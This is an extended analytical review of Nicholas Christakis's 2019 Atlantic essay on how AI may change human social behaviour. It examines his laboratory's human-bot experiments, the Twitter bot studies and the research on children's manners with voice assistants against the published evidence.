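# Nicholas Christakis's "How AI Will Rewire Us" (The Atlantic, 2019): its argument and how it has held up

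## What the essay argues and how it was received

*How AI Will Rewire Us* (2019) is an essay by Nicholas Christakis about how artificial intelligence may change the way people treat one another. The Atlantic published it in its April 2019 issue, and the title of its web page is "Will Robots Change Human Relationships?" Christakis is a physician and sociologist at Yale University, where he directs the Human Nature Lab. He is known for his research on social networks, in which he and James Fowler argued that obesity, smoking and happiness can spread among friends and relatives. In the essay, he considers whether a robot's habits, like a person's, can spread to friends of friends.

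### The argument

Christakis begins by criticizing science fiction for focusing on what robots do to the people they deal with directly. The first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, written in the 1940s, forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, and the stories about HAL 9000 and C-3PO have the same focus. Christakis thinks the larger effects may be on how people behave toward each other once machines live among them.

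Technology has disrupted human life before. Cities, which appeared between 5,000 and 10,000 years ago, packed people together, and the printing press, the telephone and the internet changed how they store and share information. Christakis argues that none of this changed what he calls the "social suite", a set of capacities that evolved over hundreds of thousands of years, including love, friendship, cooperation and teaching. These capacities are broadly the same everywhere, in cities and rural areas, with or without modern technology. He thinks AI might be the exception, because people build machines that look and act like humans and let them deep into their lives. Such machines "may change how loving or friendly or kind we are", he writes, both toward the machines and toward other people.

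Christakis takes three of his examples from his own laboratory's experiments on what he calls "hybrid systems", groups in which people and machines interact socially. In one, a robot that admitted its mistakes made its human teammates more relaxed. In another, error-prone bots (software agents acting as group members) helped people solve a colour puzzle. In the third, free-riding bots led generous players to stop giving. He also cites the political scientist Kevin Munger's bots, which reduced racist abuse online, and the Russian accounts active on Twitter before the 2016 American election. The rest of his examples come from daily life: children speaking sharply to Alexa, adults confiding in Google Assistant, driverless cars, and sex robots.

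Christakis contrasts two views of sex robots. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist at De Montfort University who directs the Campaign Against Sex Robots, warns that the machines will be dehumanising and that users may retreat from real intimacy. People who get used to using a robot for gratification might start to treat other people the same way. David Levy, a chess master turned businessman, saw mostly benefits in his 2007 book *Love and Sex With Robots*. In his view, robots bring no infections or unwanted pregnancies, and they would let people practise without shame until they became "virtuoso lovers". Levy also expected some people to prefer a robot mate, and Christakis points to a Japanese man who "married" a hologram in 2018.

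The essay doesn't side with either Levy or Richardson. Levy's case for practice and Richardson's fear of dehumanisation both assume that people would carry habits learned with a machine over to human partners, but the two disagree about which habits people would learn. A reader who doubted that assumption altogether would have to drop both arguments, and would be left with the simpler worry that a robot takes up time and desire that would otherwise have gone to a person.

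Christakis then turns to policy. Economists call costs and benefits that fall on bystanders externalities, and he calls the kind he is concerned with "social spillovers". He compares them to a company polluting the water supply and to secondhand smoke in an office. Regulators require brake lights largely to protect the driver behind, and he wants the same care for people outside the driverless car. The idea also helps with a problem Asimov had. In 1985 Asimov added a law against harming humanity but struggled to apply it, because one can estimate an injury to a person but humanity "is an abstraction". Spillovers give an investigator something more definite to look for. Because society may intervene when some people's actions affect others, Christakis asks researchers to look for these second-order effects and everyone else to discuss how to regulate them.

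The comparison to secondhand smoke is weaker than it looks. Nearly everything people do around each other affects somebody's manners, and no government regulates all of it. Smoke is a good candidate for rules because researchers can measure the harm and trace it to a source. Nobody had done that by 2019 for most of the machines in the essay, so the analogy supports the call for study much better than the call for regulation. Some of the spillovers Christakis describes are also beneficial, and the usual lesson about beneficial externalities is to encourage whatever produces them.

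The essay ends with Thomas Hobbes, who held that people need a collective agreement to keep them from disorder and cruelty. Christakis thinks Hobbes was wrong about people, because they had evolved to live together long before they formed governments. But he thinks there is no time for people to evolve to live with robots, so "we may yet require a new social contract", this time with machines. He gives no terms for the contract. The laws he takes as models bind people, such as factory owners and smokers, and it is hard to see how a machine would be a party to a contract.

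The essay's subtitle begins "For better and for worse", and the essay describes both good and bad effects. Two of the three laboratory experiments ended well for the humans. Driving alongside autonomous cars might make people less attentive, or it might make them better drivers. Almost every forecast has a "may" or a "could" in it, which fits the question on the web page better than the print headline. Christakis does not hedge about Twitter, however. He writes that the bots there helped to polarise the electorate, though the finding he describes is about retweeting.

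### Can a machine change something people inherit?

The essay's central argument leaves unclear why AI should be able to change the social suite if people inherit it and it came through cities, printing and the internet intact. Christakis himself says that humans do not have time to evolve new capacities for living with robots. Evolution is also too slow for them to lose the old ones that way, so a voice assistant will not alter anyone's genetic endowment for friendship.

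So the claim has to be about how people use these capacities, including how often they cooperate, with whom, and how kindly. That can change quickly. The players in the free-rider experiment started out generous and ended up giving nothing, though presumably they were still just as capable of generosity. One could even argue that the social suite was working normally, since reciprocity includes giving up on people who never give. But if the claim is about how people use their capacities, AI differs much less from earlier technology. Cities surely changed whom people cooperated with, and the telephone changed how friends kept in touch. Christakis judges the old inventions by whether they changed the capacities themselves, but AI by whether it changes how people use them. If he applied either standard to both, AI would look less exceptional.

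Christakis has a decent reply, which the essay only hints at. A printing press carries messages between people, but a machine that apologises, takes turns or free-rides takes a person's place in the exchange, and people may respond to it as they evolved to respond to each other. The evidence partly supports this. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, review studies in which people returned favours to computers, treated them politely and felt distress at the mistreatment of a robot. The review also reports that people have weaker emotional responses to machines and behave more selfishly once they know their partner is one. The finding about selfishness matters here because the bots in Christakis's colour and free-rider experiments passed as human.

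Scale also supports Christakis's argument, because a machine's behaviour can spread further than any rude or selfish person's. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), which Christakis co-wrote, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues point out that a software update can spread a change in one driverless car's behaviour to millions of others at once.

The best defense of the word "rewire" concerns children. Inheriting a capacity doesn't guarantee that it develops. Children are born able to learn language, for example, but they still need people to talk to. Christakis quotes Sherry Turkle, who studies technology and society at MIT, on children who grow up relating to AI instead of people and might not acquire "the equipment for empathic connection". He has a similar worry about adults, that driverless cars could let their skills of cooperation waste away. Harm of this kind wouldn't change anyone's genes, but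 it would be more serious than a bad habit, because a generation could fail to develop an ability its parents had. This is the most serious form of the argument, but the essay offers no data for it.

Several of the claims are specific enough to check. Laboratories can rerun the group experiments. Researchers can study whether children who order a voice assistant about speak more rudely to people afterwards, whether adults who confide in a device confide less in their spouses, and how attentively people drive among human drivers after spending time beside autonomous cars. It would be much harder to show that relationships in general have grown shallower or more narcissistic, and Christakis doesn't say how to measure that. His overall thesis is that AI will change how people treat each other, for better or worse, so an effect in either direction would support it. Repeated null results, or effects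 too small to be called "intense and far-reaching", would count against it.

### Reception

The immediate response was modest, mostly people sharing the essay. ArtsJournal's *Will Artificial Intelligence Rewire Our Brains?* (2019), a digest item from 4 March, answered "Maybe" and conflated two experiments, crediting apologetic robots with flexibility that error-prone bots had spread in the colour puzzle. Its title is also inaccurate, since the essay isn't about brains. Hot Air, a political news blog, reprinted the passage about the clumsy robot in *How AI will rewire us* (2019). Complexity Digest's *Will Robots Change Human Relationships?* (2019) paired the thesis with the line about bots turning generous people into "selfish jerks". Portside's *Media Bits and Bytes* listed the essay first in a roundup that also covered war, surveillance and jobs.

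The futurist Gerd Leonhard posted about the essay twice. In *How AI will rewire us (good read via TheAtlantic)*, he recommended it and quoted the free-rider experiment at length. About a week later, in *Are robots the new class of social actors?* (2019), he wrote that Christakis "calls for a 'Social Suite'" to counter dystopian scenarios, as though it were a policy proposal rather than something people already have, as the essay describes it. The mistake suggests that little of the evolutionary argument got through to readers, compared with a memorable phrase about jerks. If anyone published a letter or a critical reply, it is hard to find.

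*Machine behaviour*, published in Nature on 25 April 2019, is the weightiest text related to the essay, but it doesn't count as a response because Christakis was one of its 23 authors. The essay had already announced the new field and described robots as "a new class of social actors". In the Nature paper, Rahwan and colleagues propose studying machines roughly as biologists study animals, using four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the science of animal behaviour: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the individual acquires it, what function sustains it, and how it evolved. A machine's behaviour might persist because it pleases customers, and it might evolve through copied code and old design choices. Researchers can ask these questions about a single machine, a collection of machines, or a hybrid system of machines and people.

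Christakis's concern is only one part of that programme, which also covers algorithmic trading, policing and news ranking. The paper includes questions about whether dating algorithms alter marriage and whether robots in schools and care centres alter human development, but it doesn't predict the answers. It put his question on a research agenda in one of the most prominent scientific journals, which a magazine essay could not have done alone.

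Scholars have since described these effects more carefully than Christakis did. Tsvetkova and colleagues separate three ways in which a mixed group can turn out differently from a human one. Machines act differently from people, which changes the result even if no human adjusts. People also treat machines differently from how they treat each other. Finally, dealing with a machine, or suspecting that one is present, can influence how people act toward other people. Only this last effect, which they call third-order, is a social spillover in Christakis's sense, so a finding that a group with bots did better or worse does not by itself show a spillover. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* similarly distinguishes one-step effects, on how people respond to an AI, from two-step effects, on how they then treat each other. Most research concerns the first step, and the paper describes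 findings on the second as "limited and sometimes indirect".

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) describe how companion chatbots might damage users' ties with other people. One harm they list is a fall in the share of social influence that comes from humans, including indirect influence through friends of friends and beyond, which is close to what a network scientist would worry about. They quote Christakis, but from his 2009 work on networks, not the essay. They present their causal links as hypotheses for others to test. So six years after the essay, much of the academic work on this question still consisted of identifying what to measure.

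Turkle has written a book on the subject, *Artificial Intimacy*, which Laine Perfas (2026) introduced to Harvard readers in October 2026 in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* Turkle told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that "we start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver." The 2019 essay barely described this kind of spillover, in which a machine raises the standard that friends and partners have to meet. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports finding much the same effect.

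### How Christakis has restated it

In *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, a guest column for The Economist, Christakis (2023) centres his case on "social spillovers". He relies on the example of Alexa, arguing that nobody would buy a device that demanded elaborate courtesy, so children grow up with one that obeys brusque commands and may learn to talk to people that way. He argues that AI much simpler than chatbots built on large language models can also have profound effects, though he concedes that the chatbots may seem the most consequential machines for human behaviour. He cites the free-rider result again, giving the number of players as 1,024 where the essay had said several thousand, and adds that cooperative bots made people kinder. He also cites newer work on driving, in which automated help made people less inclined to take turns giving way.

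In an experiment by a group led by Iyad Rahwan, the first author of *Machine behaviour*, people rolled dice and reported the result. About 5 per cent were dishonest when they did this alone. The figure rose to 40 per cent when they could have another person lie for them, 50 per cent when they could have a machine do it, and 88 per cent when an AI agent could decide to cheat on their behalf. These results fit Christakis's thesis only loosely, because they show what people do through a machine. The spillover he described in 2019 would require people to be less honest in later dealings with other people.

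Christakis had also changed his proposed remedy. The essay called for a social contract with machines, but he now asked governments to evaluate whether AI systems serve human social interests and to provide for more safety testing, which is a more modest and much clearer request. He cited the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed the month before at an AI safety summit in Britain.

By March 2026, Christakis's emphasis had moved toward design. In *What Is Technology Doing to Us?* (2026), an episode of Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, he says that his laboratory works on "dumb AI to supplement human interaction" rather than very clever AI that replaces human thinking. He compares such machines to a platinum catalyst in a chemical reaction, because they help the people in a group work better together. When the example of Alexa and the rude children came up again, Harris asked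 whether anyone had tested it. Christakis replied that his laboratory had not, but he thought others had and that their results agreed with his example. That is a fair answer, but it means the example he had used since 2019 rested on other people's evidence.

Christakis declined to take a side in the wider debate over AI's dangers. He told Harris that when he listens to experts who promise an extraordinary future and experts who talk of human extinction, he feels like Tevye in *Fiddler on the Roof*, who agrees with one man, then with his opponent, and then with the bystander who objects that they can't both be right. He said he has more or less stopped trying to form a view because he is "not so expert in this area." When Harris asked how humanoid robots would affect people's manners, Christakis returned to the old argument over love and sex with robots and said he didn't know the answer.

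## Bots and robots placed in human groups

The laboratory experiments are the strongest evidence Christakis offered in 2019, because his team randomly assigned each group a kind of machine. The essay gives each experiment only a paragraph or two, and its summaries differ from the published papers in several places. He describes the colour puzzle mostly correctly. He reports better performance in the railroad game, but the study measured conversation. The result about selfish bots is hard to trace to any published data.

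### The colour puzzle

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online and ran 230 games on networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could switch at any time. The group won once no two linked players had the same colour, but players could see only their own neighbours' colours. They had five minutes, and each could earn a bonus of up to $3, which shrank over time and was lost if the group failed. The only difficulty was coordination, since no player could gain by making the group fail.

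Groups get stuck because choices that suit each player locally can still leave the whole network unsolved. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan stand in a line and have only two colours. Ann and Dan are green, and Ben and Cat are orange, so Ben and Cat clash. If Ben turns green he clashes with Ann, and if Cat turns green she clashes with Dan, so neither gains by changing alone. Ann and Dan have no clashes and so no reason to change. If Dan turns orange anyway, he creates a second clash, with Cat, but she can now fix both clashes by turning green, which solves the line. Christakis compared this kind of useful error to genetic mutation in Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior*.

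In most of the games, three bots took the place of three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot checked its neighbours' colours and switched to the least common one if it did not already have it. Some bots instead picked a colour at random 10 per cent of the time, and others 30 per cent. Shirado and Christakis also varied where the bots were placed. The table shows how many games each kind of group solved, according to the paper's supplementary information. All-human groups solved 20 of 30 games.

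| Position of the bots | No random moves | 10% random moves | 30% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Least-connected positions | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Positions chosen at random | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Only the groups with slightly random bots in the best-connected positions were clearly faster than the human-only groups, with a median solution time of 103.1 seconds against 232.4 (p = 0.015). This was one of nine comparisons, which makes such a result less surprising, and the crudest correction, multiplying the p-value by nine, would raise it to about 0.14. Shirado and Christakis had a reasonable defence. They first tested whether all the conditions could share one pattern of solution times, which looked unlikely (p = 0.024), and the evidence for the main result was stronger when they adjusted for the difficulty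 of each puzzle (p = 0.005). Still, 20 games per condition is a small sample. Groups with very random bots at the edge of the network had an even lower median, 70.6 seconds, but they left six of their 20 games unsolved, and their overall difference from the human-only groups was not significant.

Christakis wrote that groups with mistake-prone bots "consistently outperformed" groups with error-free ones. This is fair for the bots that made 10 per cent random moves, which solved more games than the error-free bots in all three positions. It isn't true of the 30 per cent bots, which did worse than error-free bots in the best-connected positions and not significantly better overall. The comparison also makes the noisy bots look more helpful than they were. Across all three positions, groups with 10 per cent bots solved 68 per cent of their games, about the same as people alone (67 per cent),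 while groups with error-free bots solved only 52 per cent. Outside the best-connected positions, adding a little error mostly offset the drawbacks of having bots.

He also wrote that the players' new flexibility spread through the network to people with no direct link to a bot, though more exactly it was the benefit that spread. With 10 per cent bots at the centre, Shirado and Christakis estimated that well-connected players made more moves that looked wrong locally, while players at the edge made fewer. Stuck clashes still took up less time across the whole network, including between pairs of people who were not connected to a bot. This is a social spillover, since the bots changed how people played with each other, and it is the best-documented one in the essay.

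The experiment is weaker evidence of how people get along. The players couldn't talk, and the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours; they preferred the error-free bots. Christakis concluded that the right AI "can improve the way humans relate to one another", but in this experiment people coordinated better while liking their neighbours' play less.

Most players didn't know that bots were present. To see whether that mattered, Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more games in which a label marked each bot. Games with labelled bots seemed slower, at 153.4 seconds against 103.1, but the difference was not significant, and with so few games they could easily have missed a real one. One player reported learning to keep changing colour so that the bots could settle conflicts with their other neighbours.

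### The robot that admitted its mistakes

Christakis wrote that a clumsy, apologetic robot "helped the groups perform better" at laying virtual railroad tracks, but the experiment could not have shown this because the researchers fixed every team's score. For *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (2018), Sebo, Traeger and colleagues sat three people at a table with a small humanoid robot called Echo. In each of 30 rounds, all four players built a stretch of track on a tablet, and the team succeeded only if every stretch was complete. The researchers wanted to compare how teams reacted to the same number of failures, so they programmed the game to withhold needed pieces at set moments. Each player, including Echo, failed exactly twice, and every team succeeded in 22 rounds. The researchers wrote that they could not study performance for this reason.

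*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020), which Christakis co-authored, reports a larger version of the experiment. The researchers analysed 153 people in 51 groups and again made each player fail twice. They reported on conversation and did not claim that any group scored higher. Christakis wrote that the robot improved performance *by* improving communication, so by "perform better" he evidently meant more than that the groups got on better, but the researchers measured only the communication.

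People whose robot made what the researchers called vulnerable remarks spoke for an average of 254 seconds during the game, about twice as long as those whose robot made neutral remarks (124 seconds) or stayed silent after each round (120 seconds). Most of the extra talk was between people. Those with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and more fun, but not more supportive. They did not divide the talking more evenly than groups with the neutral robot.

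The evidence that people became kinder or more relaxed is weaker. In the 2018 study, players consoled a teammate after 20 per cent of mistakes when Echo was vulnerable and 13 per cent when it was neutral. They laughed together after 31 per cent of mistakes with the vulnerable Echo and 19 per cent with the neutral one, and they explained their own mistakes more often with the vulnerable one. But Sebo and colleagues reported on 16 kinds of behaviour, and these three were the only ones between teammates that differed significantly, each with a p-value of about 0.04. With that many tests, one of the three could easily be due to chance. Visible signs of tension did not differ, nor did questionnaire answers about how safe people felt taking risks in the team, though some participants wrote that Echo's jokes had eased the tension.

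It is also unclear whether the apologies made people talk more. Echo made the same number of mistakes in both conditions, so the mistakes alone can't explain the difference. The vulnerable Echo apologised, but it also told corny jokes about trains and boasted about its soccer team's undefeated season. People may have chatted more because the jokes gave them something to talk about. To find out, researchers would have to compare a robot that only apologises with one that only jokes.

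The result could still help designers. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on mixed groups, reports that people judge machines more harshly than humans for mistakes. Echo's teammates rated it warmer when it admitted mistakes and joked than when it recited statistics, so admitting a mistake need not put people off.

### The selfish bots

In the colour puzzle, everyone wanted the same thing. Gächter, an economist at the University of Nottingham, suggested in a commentary that researchers also vary the incentives, since people are often like hunters tempted to leave the group and chase a rabbit alone. Players face that temptation in a public-goods game, which is the source of the essay's most quoted finding. Christakis wrote that his team gave several thousand people money to keep or donate, that two-thirds were generous at first, and that "just a few bots"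 posing as selfish players eventually ended all cooperation.

Christakis named no paper, but in his 2023 column for The Economist he described 1,024 players divided into 64 groups, which exactly matches Shirado and Christakis (2020), *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. The dates also fit, because they ran that experiment between August and November 2018, shortly before the essay came out. The initial rate of cooperation, which averaged 68 per cent across the main conditions, fits too, but the experiment had no selfish bots.

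Sixteen people played in a network, and in each of 30 rounds a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. Giving would cost a player with five neighbours 25 cents. If all five neighbours also gave, the player would receive 50 cents and gain 25 cents overall, but a free rider would keep the whole 50. Players could sometimes cut or form a link with another player, knowing whether that player had given in the previous round.

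Shirado and Christakis ran eight groups in each of eight conditions. One had no bots. In a second, the bots always gave, and in a third, they played tit-for-tat, giving at first and then copying the human neighbour's last move. The bots in the other five conditions always gave and offered people chances to change their links. In one of these five, players knew which neighbours were bots, and in another, there was only one bot. No condition included a bot that took and never gave. Shirado (2020) doesn't mention one either in the description published with the *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset*.

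The selfish bots may come from a separate, perhaps unpublished, experiment. If so, neither the essay nor the column gives a way to find it, and the number of players Christakis gave in 2023 belongs to a different set of conditions. Or Christakis may have misremembered. The closest published result comes from the paper's "engaged" bots, which introduced people to others who had just given. Cooperation in those groups fell from 69.9 to 31.7 per cent, apparently because the introductions helped free riders attach themselves to generous players. But the bots gave in every round, and almost a third of the people were still cooperating at the end.

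The missing data matter more because groups of people don't normally stay generous. In the groups with no bots, cooperation fell from 65.1 to 36.4 per cent, as it usually does in games of this kind. It declined at about the same rate in the groups with engaged bots. To show that selfish bots turn generous people into "selfish jerks", Christakis would need evidence that cooperation falls further or faster with the bots than without them, but he did not mention the human-only decline in either the essay or the column. In an article published by Longreads, he attributed a similar change to the way people are connected, saying that when the same people are connected differently, "they're mean jerks to each other".

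The published results support that explanation. The most successful bots in the main comparison offered their neighbours a chance to drop someone who had just refused to give. Cooperation in those groups rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent, and in a follow-up the approach worked even when people knew which players were bots. Extra chances to change links at random held cooperation steady at about 68 per cent. Bots that gave every time but left the links alone made no material difference to the usual decline. This contradicts the remark in Christakis's column that cooperative bots made people kinder, because people in the published experiment became more generous when the bots helped them to shun free riders.

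A later study gives the selfish-bot claim better support than anything Christakis cited for it. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two preregistered experiments with 4,171 people. Each person played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which both do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Some believed their partner was human and others believed it was a bot, but every partner followed a script that always cooperated, always cheated, played tit-for-tat or chose at random. Each participant then played with a real person.

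A bad first partner affected how people treated the next one. In the first experiment, people who had played with a constant cheater began the second game, with a new person, about as cooperatively as people who had played with a random player, but they gave up on cooperation faster, with a clear gap from the third round on. People whose first partner had played tit-for-tat or always cooperated treated the new person better. Harrell and Traeger found no sign that these effects depended on whether people thought the first partner was a machine. So a selfish bot does seem able to make people less cooperative with someone else, roughly as a selfish person would.

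The label "bot" also reduced later cooperation with a human, whatever script the partner had followed. In the first experiment, people who thought they had played with a bot had about half the odds of cooperating of those who thought they had played with a person. Christakis's argument in 2019 was mostly about what machines do, such as apologising or free-riding. Harrell and Traeger's result suggests that just believing one is dealing with a machine can make people treat each other a bit worse, even if the machine behaves well. The drop was partial, though, and was seen in a game between strangers minutes later, so it shows much less than the total collapse of cooperation described in the essay.

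### Rebukes and propaganda on Twitter

Christakis took two further examples from outside his laboratory. Kevin Munger's experiment, *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017), is the more convincing because Munger chose at random which accounts would rebuke which users. He identified white men who had used a racist slur against other people on Twitter, and used accounts he controlled to remind them that their words hurt a real person. The accounts appeared to belong to either a white man or a black man, and had either many followers or few. Only rebukes from the white account with many followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur. The essay says the effect lasted more than a month, but describes the conditions that produced it only as "certain circumstances".

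The men seem to have listened to someone who looked like a respected member of their own group. The same words had little effect when they seemed to come from a black man or someone of low status. The men had no reason to think they were hearing from a machine, so Munger's experiment is good evidence about social pressure among people, which a bot can imitate if people don't know it is a bot. An openly artificial account might have had no effect.

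Christakis's other example is the study of 5.7 million Twitter users before the 2016 American election. He writes that users regularly retweeted malicious Russian accounts much as they retweeted ordinary ones, and that conservatives were especially susceptible. This is weak support for his claim about polarisation, because people often retweet what they already believe.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in Nature Communications. They surveyed a panel of American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and matched the answers to the posts from Russian influence accounts that could have appeared in each person's feed. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation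 or voting. The study was observational and covered one platform, so they can't rule out small effects or effects through news coverage of the campaign. Still, on current evidence, Christakis's sentence about polarisation is the weakest factual claim in the essay.

The null results about the Russian accounts of 2016 offer only limited reassurance about better bots, because those accounts are a poor guide to software that can hold a different conversation with every user. In January 2026 Christakis was one of 22 authors of a paper in Science, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, according to the Human Nature Lab's publication list.

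### From simple bots to language models

The bots in the colour and public-goods games followed a few simple rules and did not speak, and Echo spoke only from a script. This simplicity helps researchers trace effects to their causes. When a bot moves at random 10 per cent of the time, an experimenter can raise the figure to 30 and see the benefit disappear. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) may change its behaviour in response to each person it interacts with, which makes it much harder to work out which part of that behaviour affected the group.

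If a bot that only changes colour can alter how strangers play with each other, an LLM agent that can argue, flatter and remember probably can too. Whether the effect will be good or bad is much harder to predict. In the colour puzzle, the same bots helped in one position and made little difference in another. In the public-goods game, a designer guided only by good intentions might well have chosen bots that introduced people to cooperators, but those bots failed to stop the decline in cooperation, while bots that helped people leave free riders reversed it.

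Christakis has continued to work on this design problem, publishing *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation* with Fu and Chen in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in March 2026. A model can compare far more arrangements than researchers can test in a laboratory, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about how people respond, and people may respond differently when the agents can talk.

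As machines improve, one of Harrell and Traeger's two effects might weaken while the other grows. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines*, people behave better toward machines that seem more human, so the label "bot" could do less harm. But a more humanlike agent's example, good or bad, might also influence people more. An experiment could separate the two effects by putting LLM agents into groups, telling only some of the players which members are agents, and observing how the people treat each other after the agents have gone.

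## Manners learned from voice assistants and driverless cars

The essay's most familiar examples are the child who orders Alexa about and the driver who shares the road with driverless cars. Both depend on carry-over, in which a person picks up a habit with a machine and then applies it to other people. To show carry-over, a researcher has to find that people who used the machine later treat others differently than comparable people who did not use it. Harrell and Traeger did this with adults in a simple game. It is harder to do with children's manners, because children can be rude without ever using a smart speaker, and families who buy one may differ from families who don't. A child who is rude to both the speaker and other people may also be rude in general, rather than have learned it from the speaker.

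### Children and voice assistants

Christakis has become more definite about this example. In the 2019 essay, he reported only that parents had "begun to worry" that rudeness would spread, and he cited no study of the effect. In his 2023 column, he wrote that children "may quickly learn" that speaking rudely to people is normal. In the 2026 episode of Making Sense, he said that children do pick up the habit and are "rude to other children" on the playground. He called this a toy example and, because his laboratory hadn't tested it, relied on other people's work, which only partly supports him.

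The most relevant experiment is by Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* In it, 22 children aged five to ten chatted with a tablet character that a researcher secretly operated from elsewhere. The character told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. The child then talked to a second character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher. Each of them began speaking slowly at some point, and nobody reminded the child of the word. Parents repeated the test at home.

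Seventeen of the 22 children said "bungo" to the second character. Thirteen of the 19 whose parents remembered to slow down said it to the parent, and 11 of 20 said it at home. Only four of the 22 said it to the researcher, and most of the others waited patiently while she dragged out her question.

The study had no comparison group, but that hardly matters for the word "bungo." It is made up, so a child who said it to a parent must have learned it in the experiment. A verbal habit can therefore pass from a device to a person within about an hour. Children can learn rudeness anywhere, so a study of rudeness would need a comparison group of children who hadn't used the device.

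Most of the children also weren't being rude. Eleven of the 13 who said "bungo" to a parent did so playfully, and several parents described it as an inside joke. The parents were imitating the machine, which more or less invited the joke. Two children got annoyed, and one of them begged her mother to stop turning into a robot. Hiniker and colleagues concluded that children pick up such routines quickly but are selective about where they use them. They tested this in a single session and did not test how children talk to each other, as in Christakis's playground example. A friend is less familiar than a parent but more familiar than a visiting researcher, so the results could suggest either that children would use the routine with friends or that they wouldn't.

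Jordan Shapiro, a Temple University professor who wrote a book about raising children with technology, doubts there is much to worry about. In *Don't Worry If Your Kids Aren't Polite to Alexa* (Nautilus, 2022), he argues that children can tell a device from a person and are capable of "code switching" between the two. He sees voice assistants as another form of media, like television, which nobody expects to teach manners. He worries more about privacy, and would rather his children did not think they had to say "please" to a surveillance system.

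Some evidence supports Shapiro's view. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* describes several children who objected that a parent was talking like a robot, so they had firm ideas about who should talk that way. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* reports that both age groups speak differently to voice assistants than to people. But in the workshops described in *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022), children sometimes found the agents warmer and more human-like than their parents did.

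But a child can know the difference and still carry a habit over. The children who said "bungo" to their mothers knew that their mothers were not tablets. Shapiro's objection works best against the idea that children confuse people with machines, but Christakis's argument requires only that a child who gets what she wants by barking commands will try it elsewhere. Whether she keeps doing it presumably depends on how people respond. A parent who withholds the juice until she says "please" is teaching her to ask politely, which Alexa doesn't do.

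The one direct attempt to look for the effect among adults was Burton and Gaskin's *Thank You, Siri* (2019), which surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. According to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), Burton and Gaskin had expected people's treatment of assistants to affect how they treated each other, but found little reason to think that it did. They thought the result would be different for children. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) noted that the work was preliminary and covered only college students, whose manners were mostly settled before they owned a smart speaker.

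Even a correlation between abusing machines and abusing people would not have shown that one causes the other. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, cite a study by Strait and colleagues in which people who were abusive toward robots were also more abusive in their other tweets. Strait and colleagues attributed this to differences in how antisocial people already were. Lima and Morisseau discuss the worry that insulting female-voiced assistants makes people more abusive toward women, but see little evidence that people carry this behaviour into real life. They compare the worry to the old fear that video games make players violent, which researchers have largely reassessed. They point out that technology companies don't release users' conversations, so nobody outside knows how often people insult their assistants. They call for controlled experiments combined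 with studies that follow people over time.

Companies responded to parents' concerns long before anyone had such evidence. In 2018, a year before the essay, Amazon gave Alexa an optional "Magic Word" feature that acknowledges good manners, and Google added a similar feature, "Pretty Please". Many psychologists thought the problem was smaller than parents feared, according to the University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018). *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) still describes the concerns behind these features as "anecdotal".

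The features also complicate Christakis's argument that nobody would buy a device that demanded elaborate courtesy. He is probably right about adults asking for the weather, but the companies evidently thought parents would welcome a device that encouraged some courtesy in children. If brusque habits carry over to people, polite ones should too. A researcher could test this by turning the feature on in a randomly chosen half of a group of homes and, a few months later, asking teachers who didn't know which homes had it to rate the children's manners. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites research in which gracious corrections from voice assistants made users more polite, but users who felt morally judged sometimes resisted.

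Christakis's argument depends on a device that works best when people give it short orders. Assistants built on large language models can follow ordinary speech, so a child has less to gain from being curt with them. People may be curt anyway. *No Universal Courtesy* describes a mid-2024 experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness declined faster over a session with an AI than it did between humans. A human-like avatar slowed the decline. The experiment shows how people treat an AI, but finding out how they then treat other people would require observing those later interactions.

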